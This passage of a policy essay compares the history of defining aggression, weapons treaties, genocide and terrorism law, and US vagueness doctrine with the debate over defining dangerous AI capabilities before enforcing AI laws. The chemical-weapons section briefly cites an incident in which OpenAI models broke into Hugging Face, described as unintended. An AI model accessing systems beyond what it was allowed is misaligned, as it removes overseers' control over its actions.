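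The lack of a definition did the prosecution little harm. Jackson later explained that records of Hitler's conferences with his generals showed the attacks were aggressive "by any permissible definition", and that hardly any defendant denied it. The defence did argue that Germany invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing, but the tribunal rejected this because Germany had not drawn up its plans to forestall an imminent landing.

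Austria was harder to classify because Germany annexed it in March 1938 without meeting military resistance. The first tribunal called this an aggressive step but not an act of aggression. In the later trial of German ministry officials, American judges decided that it was aggression, because whether an invasion counts as aggression could not depend on whether the victim fought back. The 1933 list would have settled the question, since it includes any invasion, with or without a declaration of war.

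Although the crime was undefined, the later courts convicted few of the people charged with it. De Hoon counts 52 people charged with crimes against peace and five convicted. Weisbord writes that judges acquitted generals who had not made policy, and also acquitted directors of the chemical company IG Farben because the evidence did not show that they knew Germany was rearming for a war of aggression. A French court reversed the one conviction in the case against the Röchling steel firm.

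### Pal's dissent at Tokyo

The tribunal that tried Japan's leaders followed the same reasoning and convicted most of them of crimes against peace, again without making clear how an aggressive war differs from other wars. More than a dozen received prison sentences for crimes against peace alone.

Radhabinod Pal, the Indian judge, would have acquitted every defendant. He thought the distinction between aggressive and defensive war was useful only for propaganda, and that the tribunal was punishing Japan for losing. He also objected that a ban on aggression protects whoever already holds power and territory, which in 1948 included the European empires in Asia. The Dutch judge, Bert Röling, agreed with him that aggression was not a crime under international law at the time.

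A clear list of forbidden acts would have met part of Pal's complaint, because Japanese ministers could have read it beforehand. But it would not have put any Allied leader on trial or stopped the United States from sparing Emperor Hirohito, one of the acts of political interference that damaged the trial's reputation. Dean Ball fears similar favouritism from officials who enforce AI laws.

### Thirty years of committees

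The UN Charter of 1945 lets the Security Council act against a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but defines none of them. The United States and Britain led the majority that opposed defining aggression in the Charter, though they demanded a definition in London the same year. Jackson told the London conference that the two cases differed, because a definition for the UN's future policy would be much harder to write than one for a court, and because the tribunal had to reach a decision while the UN did not.

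The Charter's broad wording was enough for the Security Council to order states to stop using force. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council found a breach of the peace on the same day and demanded that Iraq withdraw. It later authorised a war to enforce the demand. De Hoon finds only five situations in which the Council has called an unlawful use of force "aggression", and one of them concerned Iraq's treatment of diplomats in Kuwait, not the invasion itself.

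The General Assembly had begun work on a code of international offences soon after the war, and a committee was considering an international criminal court. In 1954 the Assembly postponed both until another committee had reported on the definition of aggression, and they stayed postponed for many years. The lack of a definition of aggression therefore also delayed a court that might have tried other crimes.

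The successive committees had 15, 19, 21 and 35 members. During their sessions and the periods when they failed to meet, Soviet troops crushed a revolt in Hungary, war broke out around the Suez Canal and American forces fought in Vietnam. Benjamin Ferencz, a former Nuremberg prosecutor, remarked that it was "easier to commit aggression than to define it".

Governments changed their positions on defining aggression as their interests changed. The Soviet Union proposed a definition in 1933, opposed one in 1945 and proposed one again in 1950. The United States demanded one in London and resisted one at the UN. France opposed one in London and at first at the UN, but later accepted one. These reversals suggest that finding the right words was not the only obstacle.

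The deadlock broke in 1969, when six governments that had opposed any definition, including the American and British, submitted a draft. Delegates now had three rival drafts to compare, and they moved from arguing about whether to have a definition to arguing about the differences between the drafts. The General Assembly adopted Resolution 3314 by consensus in December 1974.

The resolution describes aggression as one state's use of armed force against another's sovereignty, territory or independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN Charter. Article 3 lists examples, such as invasion, bombardment, blockade and the sending of armed bands. Under Article 4, the list is not exhaustive and the Security Council may add to it. Under Article 2, the first unlawful use of force counts as evidence of aggression, but the Council may decide that a finding of aggression would not be justified.

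The Security Council therefore decides whether an act is aggression, whether or not the act is on the list, and each of the five permanent members can veto a finding against itself or an ally. The delegates disagreed about the meaning of the text they had adopted. Romania and Yugoslavia thought that the state that struck first was the aggressor unless the Council excused it, while the United States and Britain thought that no state was the aggressor until the Council made a finding. Article 5 calls a "war of aggression" a crime, but the rest of the text concerns "acts" of aggression, so governments could accept the text without conceding that every such act was criminal.

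Bassiouni observes that neither the UN Security Council nor the General Assembly ever relied on the definition of aggression. In the 1990s the International Law Commission, the UN's expert drafting body, considered it too vague to support a prosecution.

### A crime that the court could not try

In July 1998, 120 states voted in Rome to create the International Criminal Court (ICC). They could not agree on aggression, so they adopted a compromise proposed by members of the Non-Aligned Movement. The treaty named aggression as one of the court's crimes, but Article 5(2) withheld the power to try it until the members had defined it and set the conditions for hearing a case. The earliest they could do this was seven years after the treaty came into force.

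Britain had joined the court before it took part in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and people wrote to the court's prosecutor to complain that the war was illegal. In February 2006 the prosecutor, Luis Moreno-Ocampo, replied that he could examine how the war had been fought but not the decision to start it, because the court's members had not yet defined aggression.

The members adopted a definition in Kampala, Uganda, in June 2010. It repeats the 1974 general description and list of acts, and adds two limits. Only someone who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime, which excludes ordinary soldiers. The act must also be a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter, judged by its character, gravity and scale.

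Negotiators wanted the word "manifest" to exclude border skirmishes and uses of force whose legality lawyers seriously dispute. Many had in mind humanitarian interventions such as NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, which an independent commission had called "illegal but legitimate". Harold Koh, representing the United States, argued that leaders who use force to prevent genocide or other atrocities do not commit a manifest violation, whatever one thinks of its legality. Claus Kreß, a German negotiator, trusted reasonable lawyers to tell a spurious excuse from an arguable one. Another lawyer, Andreas Paulus, objected that something obvious to one person may be completely obscure to another.

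De Hoon thinks that if judges take Koh's view, the invasion of Iraq and Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea may both fall outside the crime. Some of the best-known cases are still in doubt after 65 years of work. The negotiators had moved the difficult decision from the Security Council to the court's judges, who would have to make it case by case.

### Who can be tried

The court still could not use its new definition, because the members had agreed in Kampala that this would require a further decision, in 2017 at the earliest. They made that decision in New York on 14 December 2017, and the court's power to use the definition began on 17 July 2018, exactly twenty years after the treaty was adopted in Rome.

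States also restricted which leaders the International Criminal Court could try for aggression. If the Security Council refers a case, the court can try leaders of any country. Otherwise it can't try the nationals of a country that has not joined the court, even if that country attacks a member. Members may opt out of the court's jurisdiction over aggression in advance. Britain, France, Japan, Canada, Norway and Colombia won a further exemption in New York for the nationals of any member that has not ratified the aggression amendments.

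Under these rules, the court cannot prosecute Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as aggression. In March 2023 it issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children, a war crime. The court can try nationals of a non-member such as Russia for war crimes committed in Ukraine, but it can try them for aggression only if the Security Council refers the case, and Russia can veto a referral. The invasion would qualify as aggression under every text since 1933, so the definition isn't what prevents a prosecution.

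The members reviewed the rules in July 2025. Some proposed giving the court the same jurisdiction over aggression as it has over the other crimes it can try, but the members did not adopt the change.

Ukraine and the Council of Europe had by then agreed, in June 2025, to set up a special tribunal. Kyiv Independent's *Parliament backs Ukraine's joining management committee of special tribunal on Russian aggression* reports that 37 other countries and the European Union intend to take part. At least 16 participants must complete their domestic procedures before the tribunal's management committee can operate. Ukraine became the tenth on 25 November 2026, and UNN's *Zelenskyy signed the law on Ukraine's participation* reports that the president has since signed the law. Once the committee exists, staff can begin to build the court in The Hague, which ULAG's *The Special Tribunal for the Crime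 of Aggression* (2026) calls the "skeleton phase". The tribunal should start work in 2027, five years after the full-scale invasion.

The Kyiv Independent describes this as the first effort since Nuremberg and Tokyo to prosecute a country's leaders for a war of aggression. If so, the ICC had brought no such case in its first eight years with the power to do so.

Ukraine's own courts moved faster. According to *How Ukraine prosecutes the crime of aggression* (Zubova, 2026), they convicted several Russian and Ukrainian nationals of aggression and have since refined the crime's definition and scope to comply with international law.

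### What caused the delay

The American lawyer Michael Glennon, who called aggression a "blank-prose crime" in 2010, thought the obstacles to a definition were political and cultural. Governments disagree about when force is justified, and better drafting can't remove that disagreement. Others put more weight on the missing definition, because it gave governments a lawful reason to wait.

The jurisdiction rules are good evidence for Glennon's explanation. If governments had only been waiting for a definition, they could have let the court begin soon after 2010. Instead, they added a delay of at least six and a half years, an opt-out and exemptions for countries that stayed outside, which all protect leaders from trial without making the crime any clearer. Genocide, too, had an agreed definition from 1948 but no international trial until the 1990s.

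The missing definition still mattered, because without it Article 5(2) barred Moreno-Ocampo from investigating the decision to invade Iraq, however much he wanted to. It also helped reluctant governments, whose diplomats could sound responsible by asking for more work on the definition, when asking for immunity for their own prime ministers would have been embarrassing. Article 5(2) set no deadline and no fallback, so any government that disliked the crime could prolong the wait by continuing to disagree.

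Political reluctance was probably the main cause of the delay, and making enforcement depend on a definition let reluctant governments legally block it by not agreeing on one. The reluctance and the lack of a definition are also hard to separate, since governments could not define aggression partly because each wanted a definition that covered other countries' wars but not its own.

### What each side of the AI dispute can take from this

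Nuremberg shows that binding enforcement is possible before the law defines what it forbids, because the court imposed life imprisonment for a crime that its charter did not define. This history does less to undermine the claim that punishment should wait for a definition. Lawyers still dispute the convictions eighty years later, and Germany's leaders could not appeal because the country had surrendered unconditionally. A developer fined under an AI law could challenge the fine in domestic courts, which take the legality principle seriously.

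People who want to define capabilities first can also cite Jackson, who badly wanted convictions and still wanted a definition. He feared that without one the defendants would turn the trial into an argument about who had driven them to war. If prosecutors charged a company under the Sanders and Casar bill with having a system that "could lead to" superintelligence, its lawyers might well argue that it had to keep up with rivals who were building the same thing. Hitler's conference records made this sort of defence hopeless, but a prosecutor can't count on finding anything as damning in a company's files.

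People who want to enforce the law now can cite Article 5(2), which wrote the define-first approach into a treaty. As a result, the treaty had no definition of aggression for twelve years and gave no jurisdiction over it for twenty. Supporters of enforcing now can add that a court doesn't need an exact boundary to decide a clear case. Germany had clearly attacked Poland, whether or not its takeover of Austria also counted as aggression.

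The 1974 resolution also uses something like a proxy for aggression. Article 2 treats firing first as evidence, because who fired first is usually easier to establish than who was the aggressor. The EU similarly treats training compute as evidence of capability. The European Commission can set that evidence aside, and it doesn't train frontier models. Under the resolution that power belongs to the Security Council, whose permanent members are among the states most likely to be accused.

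Even a definition of something as old as war can go out of date. The law professor Mark Drumbl complained in 2009 that negotiators had kept to a decades-old idea of aggression that left out terrorism and massive cyberattacks. In 2017 Bassiouni went further and suggested abandoning the crime, partly because states could now use cyber technology and autonomous weapons to achieve what had once required an invasion. But in 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, sending columns of tanks towards Kyiv. Legislators who revise a list of dangerous AI capabilities should therefore be slow to remove old entries.

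The most useful lesson for someone drafting an AI law is that the rule in force while a definition is missing determines who benefits from delay. Under the Rome treaty, leaders could not be prosecuted for aggression until governments agreed, so delay favoured anyone who opposed the law. The Sanders and Casar pause would reverse this by stopping large training runs until a new department had written its rules. A legislature that wants to define capabilities first could take a middle course by setting a deadline. For example, a limit on training compute could take effect automatically if the regulator had published no capability thresholds within two years.

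### Where the comparison fails

No international body can impose a definition of aggression on the great powers, so negotiators spent decades looking for words that everyone would accept. Consent matters much less in domestic law, and California did not need OpenAI's to pass its law. The history of aggression is therefore a better guide to the prospects of a worldwide AI treaty, such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted, than to those of domestic laws, because the United States and China would have to accept the treaty's limits on themselves.

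Disputes about aggression also differ from disputes about AI capabilities. Everybody knew that German troops were in Norway and American troops were in Iraq, and the argument was over whether they had a good enough reason to be there. Few people would defend an AI model that gave terrorists serious help with a pandemic, but experts may disagree about whether a particular model can give that help. Jackson's solution of ruling out excuses in advance would not help an inspector who can't establish what the model can do.

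Judges can also use orders, maps and minutes of meetings to infer aggression from what people did and intended. But a capability is a property of the model that its developer may not know about, and records of the developer's intentions can't prove that it exists.

The main difference between aggression and dangerous AI capabilities is that courts judge aggression after the attack, while a regulator would have to judge a capability before anyone was hurt. The Nuremberg charter made planning and preparation criminal, but it is a weak precedent for acting early because the tribunal was dealing with plans that Germany had carried out. No definition from 1933 to 2010 treats having a powerful army as aggression, even though an army is the capability that makes an invasion possible. When governments have wanted to restrict dangerous weapons, they have written separate treaties.

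## What weapons treaties, genocide law and terrorism law defined first

Hernandez's main precedent for precise AI definitions is nuclear arms control. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, she writes that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors. She cites zero-yield tests, 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Officials use all of these figures, but no treaty sets any of them as the limit of what is forbidden.

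### Four nuclear figures

Governments tried to abolish nuclear weapons before anyone had worked out what to measure. Chesterman (2021) recounts in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that the UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission to recommend how to eliminate them. The Soviet Union rejected a Western plan to give an international body control of everything from raw materials to power stations. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed instead to share nuclear technology with countries that promised not to build bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks whether countries keep such promises, was founded four years later.

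The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the promise into a general ban. Countries without nuclear weapons may not make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The treaty defines neither term, but it defines a "nuclear-weapon State" as one that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. Diplomats took more care over which countries the ban covered than over what it prohibited, probably because everyone could recognise an atomic bomb. It is harder to tell whether a country with reactors and uranium is secretly preparing to build one.

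The IAEA calls its figures for plutonium and uranium "significant quantities", meaning the approximate amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The agency uses them to decide how large a loss its inspectors should be able to detect. The treaty still forbids making a bomb from less than a significant quantity, such as the 6 kg of plutonium that the Nagasaki bomb roughly contained. A state can also legally hold far more than a significant quantity. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium, over 5,000 significant quantities, and breaks no rule because it holds the material for peaceful use under inspection. The uranium figure is also slightly different from the one Hernandez gives. It counts 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, so a significant quantity of uranium enriched to only 20% weighs 125 kg.

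The International Atomic Energy Agency can act without showing that a country has diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material. In September 2005 its board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement by concealing material and activities for years, and the Security Council imposed sanctions at the end of 2006. An AI law could similarly penalise a developer for hiding test results, even if nobody had yet settled which results show that a model is too dangerous.

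The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of export guidelines that seven governments announced in 1987 and 35 now follow. Members agree to refuse nearly all exports of rockets and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, but they may build such missiles for themselves. The guidelines are voluntary and gain legal force only when a government writes them into its own licensing law, under which an exporter can go to prison. Governments can also reinterpret them, as the United States did in 2020 by deciding to treat large drones slower than 800 km/h as less sensitive.

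The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", but it does not define an explosion or give a yield figure. The Clinton administration's analysis for the Senate said the United States had thought a technical definition unnecessary and probably troublesome. The main nuclear powers said publicly that they interpreted the ban as "zero yield", meaning that it allows no yield at all. American officials have since accused Russia of breaching this standard with tiny tests, which are hard to confirm or rule out with a monitoring network built to detect explosions of about a kiloton.

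The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never come into force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so or, in Russia's case, have withdrawn their ratification. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have conducted a full nuclear test explosion since 1998. The political consequences of testing seem to have deterred other countries, even without a binding treaty or an agreed technical definition.

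### Missile treaties with real limits

Hernandez could have chosen stronger examples, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. It set a precise threshold, banning American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries sent inspectors to each other's sites and had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, which eliminated the whole class.

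The United States later accused Russia of testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond the same 500 km threshold. Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 km. Having an exact limit did not help the two governments agree on whether the missile exceeded it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

Iraq had less room to argue. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council banned it from having ballistic missiles with a range over 150 km. In February 2003, UN inspectors concluded that its Al Samoud 2 missile broke the limit, since it had flown as far as 183 km in tests. Iraq began destroying the missiles within weeks under threat of invasion, but was still invaded. The inspectors could prove the breach quickly because anyone with the flight records can check how far a missile flew. A capability threshold for AI would be much more attractive if an evaluation could measure capabilities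 as reliably.

### Chemical weapons: a broad ban and a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines a broad ban with detailed lists. It treats any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. A toxic chemical is any that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. That definition covers many ordinary garden products, so whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends mainly on its owner's purpose.

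An annex then sorts particular chemicals into three schedules, which determine what countries must declare and where inspectors may go. It states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Thiodiglycol, for instance, is used to make both ballpoint-pen ink and mustard gas. A country must declare any plant that makes more than a tonne of it a year, and inspectors may visit those that make more than ten tonnes. Making even 900 grams for mustard gas breaks the ban, although a plant that makes 900 kg a year for ink has nothing to declare. A few of the quantity limits are themselves prohibitions. For example, no country may hold more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous group of chemicals, which includes sarin.

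The ban is broader than the lists, so it covers weapons that the drafters did not list. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the lists. It still counted as a chemical weapon, and the convention's members added this family of agents to the lists from June 2020. Chlorine remains unlisted because water companies need it. But investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspection body, concluded that Syria's air force had dropped it on the town of Saraqib in 2018.

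By July 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the convention, is much weaker against a member that cheats. After Syria used chemical weapons, the other members suspended its voting rights in 2021, which was a light penalty for such attacks.

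An AI statute could borrow this structure. Courts would enforce a general prohibition, and inspectors would use a list of tests, which a regulator could update, to decide which models to examine. But the chemical ban depends on what people intend. OpenAI did not intend its models to break into Hugging Face, so a ban based on the developer's purpose would not have covered that incident. Legislators who want to prevent accidents would have to base the general prohibition on what a model can do, so they would still need to define which capabilities are dangerous.

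### Biological weapons: the same ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also uses purpose to define what it bans. It forbids developing or keeping germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It sets no thresholds, lists no organisms and has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

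The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention, then ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. A factory for weaponised anthrax was clearly illegal without a better definition, but other governments needed a way to inspect it.

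Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected their draft. American officials argued that inspectors would not catch determined cheats and might expose companies' secrets. They had a point about cheats, because a laboratory can grow anthrax in the same kind of equipment that it uses for vaccines, and can dispose of it before inspectors arrive. The chemical convention may have a better record partly because tonnes of nerve gas are harder to hide. A copied AI model is closer to anthrax in how easily it can be hidden.

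### Autonomous weapons: twelve years on a definition

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a 2013 mandate and informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. A formal group of government experts then took over. The 2021 review conference ended without progress, and The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others had blocked any move towards binding rules.

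Throughout, governments disagreed about what counted as an autonomous weapon. Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, calls the definition arguably one of the major obstacles to an effective international response. For decades, warships have carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a sailor's approval, so a broad definition covers equipment that navies already rely on. British military doctrine of 2017, by contrast, reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, and no such weapon existed.

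By December 2025 the group had a provisional description. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person sets the target's parameters beforehand, and it can be classed as "lethal" even if it doesn't kill anybody. The text also left room to exclude certain types of system later.

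On 4 September 2026 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained a revised description, according to an unofficial automatic transcript from the United Nations. He said it depended on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had declined to define the weapons by their design purpose or primary function. If an officer picks out one column of tanks and sends a drone to attack it, the chair's explanation suggests the drone could fall outside the description, because a person chose that group of targets. If the officer tells the drone to attack any tanks it finds in a valley, the description covers the drone because it chooses the targets.

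This definition is based on capability, as Hernandez wants for AI, but it is easier to write because it depends only on whether a weapon can choose targets at all. A drone meets it even if it usually chooses the wrong target. Help with biological weapons, by contrast, is a matter of degree, since almost any model that can explain a biology textbook gives some help.

The experts adopted their report by consensus that evening. The chair reported to a preparatory meeting the following week, after 30 days of formal sessions over three years, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At that meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing reason for new prohibitions.

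Supporters of a treaty thought the text was good enough to start with. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross had called the draft definition "workable and principled" in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), while asking for an additional ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the text.

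The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts received two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

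If the lack of a definition had been the main obstacle, opposition should have weakened once the experts agreed on one, but it was still there eleven weeks later. Liu and Harjani (2026), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had already attributed the split to geopolitical tensions and the interests of defence industries. The September agreement is an imperfect test, however, because some governments accepted the wording partly because they understood that it committed them to nothing. Turkey stated this understanding a few hours before the group adopted the report. It would probably have been more suspicious of the definition if it had affected Turkey's own drones.

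Some observers at Geneva suggested that countries that want a ban could negotiate one without the consensus rule. Campaigners against landmines did this in the 1990s after disappointing talks under the same convention. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans mines that explode through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person", words that the Red Cross has adapted for its proposed ban. The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left because they fear a Russian attack. An AI treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the leading developers.

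### Genocide: fifty years from definition to conviction

The Genocide Convention of 1948 defined genocide from the start as any of five acts, including killing, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The drafters left out political groups, partly because the Soviet Union objected. Most people who died under the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia were therefore hard to count as victims of genocide. In 2018, an internationally backed court convicted two of the regime's leaders of genocide for the treatment of minorities.

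The Genocide Convention's clear definition did not make governments act, and it gave reluctant officials a reason to avoid the word "genocide". While Rwandan militias were killing hundreds of thousands of Tutsi in 1994, American officials would say only that "acts of genocide" might have occurred. An internal Pentagon paper warned that a finding of genocide could commit the government to do something.

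The definition was useful once governments wanted trials. The Security Council created a tribunal for Rwanda in November 1994 and copied the 1948 wording into its statute. On 2 September 1998 the tribunal convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, a former mayor, of genocide, the first such conviction by an international court. An Israeli court had already convicted Adolf Eichmann in 1961 under a national law modelled on the convention.

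The judges at the Rwanda tribunal still had to interpret the Genocide Convention's definition, which was then about fifty years old. Tutsi and Hutu shared a language and a culture, so it was unclear whether the Tutsi were a separate ethnic group. The judges relied partly on the identity cards that classified every Rwandan, and reasoned that the drafters had meant to protect any stable and permanent group. Because the definition existed before the killings, the tribunal avoided the argument over retroactive law that arose at Nuremberg.

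### Terrorism: treaties without the general term

Governments have punished terrorism for decades without agreeing on what it is. A 1937 League of Nations convention defined it as criminal acts against a state meant to create terror, but only India ratified the convention. From the 1960s, diplomats instead wrote separate treaties on hijacking, hostage-taking, bombing and other acts.

These treaties can be very exact. The Hague Convention of 1970 makes it an offence to seize an aircraft in flight by force or threat, and it counts an aircraft as in flight from when its outside doors close after boarding until one opens to let passengers off. A country that finds a suspected hijacker must either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors. In 1985 Fawaz Yunis and others hijacked a Jordanian airliner in Beirut with Americans on board. American agents later seized him at sea. A court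 in Washington convicted him of air piracy and hostage-taking in 1989, and the jury did not have to decide whether he was a terrorist.

The drawback is that the list tends to grow after attacks. States had no equivalent treaty on seizing ships until 1988, three years after gunmen hijacked the cruise liner Achille Lauro and murdered a passenger. A list of forbidden uses of AI might grow in the same way.

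Negotiators have also worked on a comprehensive convention on terrorism since 2000. They remain divided over whether it should cover people fighting a foreign occupation and how it should treat national armies. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council ordered every country to make the financing of terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' money, without defining terrorism. Governments complied using their own definitions, some of which were broad enough to cover peaceful opponents. This is strong evidence that binding duties can come before a definition, and that Dean Ball's fear of vague powers is reasonable.

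### Comparing the cases

The clearest successes in the table below are the destruction of intermediate-range missiles and of declared chemical weapons. The missile treaty began with a numerical limit and the chemical weapons treaty with a broad ban, but inspectors checked both. Both approaches have also failed. Genocide was defined exactly, yet no international trial followed for decades, and the broad ban on biological weapons did not stop the Soviet programme. Inspection and political will seem to matter more than whether the law starts with an exact definition or a broad ban.

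This pattern is weak evidence. There are only nine cases, they differ in many ways at once, and they were chosen largely because they are famous or cited in arguments about AI. A different selection might look more favourable to Hernandez. As with aggression, most of the nine cases are also a better guide to a worldwide AI treaty than to a national law.

| Prohibition | What came first | Inspection | What followed |
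|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Broad ban; "nuclear weapon" undefined | Yes, with significant quantities as a yardstick | Sanctions on Iran and North Korea; North Korea still built a bomb |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | Broad ban; "explosion" undefined | Monitoring network; on-site inspection only once in force | Not in force; only North Korea is known to have held full tests since 1998 |
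| Missile export guidelines, 1987 | Numerical threshold, voluntary | None | Members refuse exports under national law |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Numerical threshold | Yes, for 13 years | 2,692 missiles destroyed; collapse in 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Broad ban by purpose, with lists for inspectors | Yes | All declared stocks destroyed; Syria lost its vote |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Broad ban by purpose | None | Secret Soviet programme; no penalty under the treaty |
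| Autonomous weapons talks, since 2014 | Definition, agreed provisionally in 2026 | None | No dedicated ban; talks extended for two years |
| Genocide Convention, 1948 | Definition | None | First conviction by an international tribunal in 1998 |
| Terrorism treaties, since 1963 | Definitions of specific acts; no general one | None in most | Prosecutions in national courts |

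## How precise a law must be before courts will enforce it

Clarity matters more in a national AI law than in most treaties, because a company charged under a vague statute can ask a judge to throw the case out, while a government that thinks a treaty is vague can refuse to sign it. But judges rarely require anything as exact as a test score. They require more precision when the penalty is severe, and less when the law applies to businesses with lawyers.

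### Fair notice and restraint on officials

The legality principle forbids punishing people for conduct that was not an offence when they engaged in it. Article 22 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, states this principle and requires judges to read the definition of a crime strictly, not extend it by analogy, and resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights also bars retroactive punishment, including a heavier sentence than the one that applied when the offence was committed. It makes an exception for acts that were already criminal under "the general principles of law recognised by civilised nations". The drafters included this exception partly to protect convictions like those at Nuremberg.

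The US Constitution prohibits retroactive criminal laws too, and American judges derive a separate rule against vague laws from its guarantee of due process. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court gave two main reasons for the rule. People should have a reasonable chance to know what the law prohibits, so they can avoid doing it. Officials also need explicit standards, because without them police officers, judges and juries end up making policy case by case and may treat people unequally.

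A law can give fair notice without restraining officials. If a motorway had a speed limit of 5 km/h, every driver would know exactly what was illegal. But every driver would break the limit, and the police could stop whomever they disliked. Judges would not call such a law vague, so the vagueness doctrine offers little protection against a precise law that nearly everyone breaks.

### Turpentine and sugar

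The Sherman Act of 1890 made it a crime to conspire to restrain trade. In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that the Act covered only undue restraints, without saying how much restraint was undue. Soon afterwards, the officers of a turpentine trading company appealed their convictions under the Act. Prosecutors had accused them of selling far below cost and spreading false figures about stocks on hand to ruin their competitors. The officers argued that an honest man could go to prison because a jury later disagreed with him about what was undue.

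Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court in *Nash v. United States* (1913), said that the law is full of cases in which "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly". For example, whether a driver who kills someone is guilty of murder or manslaughter can depend on how dangerously he drove. The Court found no constitutional obstacle to enforcing the Sherman Act, but it reversed the convictions because the trial judge's instructions would have let the jury convict the defendants of conspiracy merely for cheating over the grade of their rosin.

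*Nash* is the best American authority for enforcing an AI law under broad terms, but Holmes himself limited it a year later. Kentucky allowed producers to combine as long as they did not raise prices above "real value", the price the goods would have fetched in a fair market under normal conditions. In *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914), Holmes wrote that this required "gifts that mankind does not possess", because a manufacturer would have to calculate a price for a market that did not exist. He thought the Sherman Act was different because long experience and many earlier cases helped traders avoid breaking it.

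In 1921 the US Supreme Court struck down a wartime law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, in a case against a St Louis grocer. Judges will tolerate a vague term when past practice gives it meaning, as centuries of cases did for "restraint of trade". At least for criminal law, this supports Dean Ball's view that standards should grow out of experience. There are no such cases on how much a model may speed up AI research.

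### The shop that sold roach clips

In 1978 a village in Illinois began requiring a $150 licence for any business that sold items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Sellers had to record each buyer's name and address for the police, and could be fined up to $500 for each day they broke the rule. The Flipside, a local shop, sold pipes, clips for holding the end of a marijuana cigarette, and a mirror with the word "Cocaine" painted on it. The village had a procedure for clarifying its licensing rules, but the owner sued instead of using it.

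An appeals court struck down the ordinance, partly because it might cover paper clips on sale next to *Rolling Stone* magazine. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The Flipside, Hoffman Estates, Inc.* (1982). The justices looked first at what this shop had done. It had sold roach clips and displayed pipes close to a book called *Marijuana Grower's Guide*, and no reasonable shopkeeper could have doubted that the ordinance covered both. The Court left the question of paper clips for a case in which someone was prosecuted for selling them.

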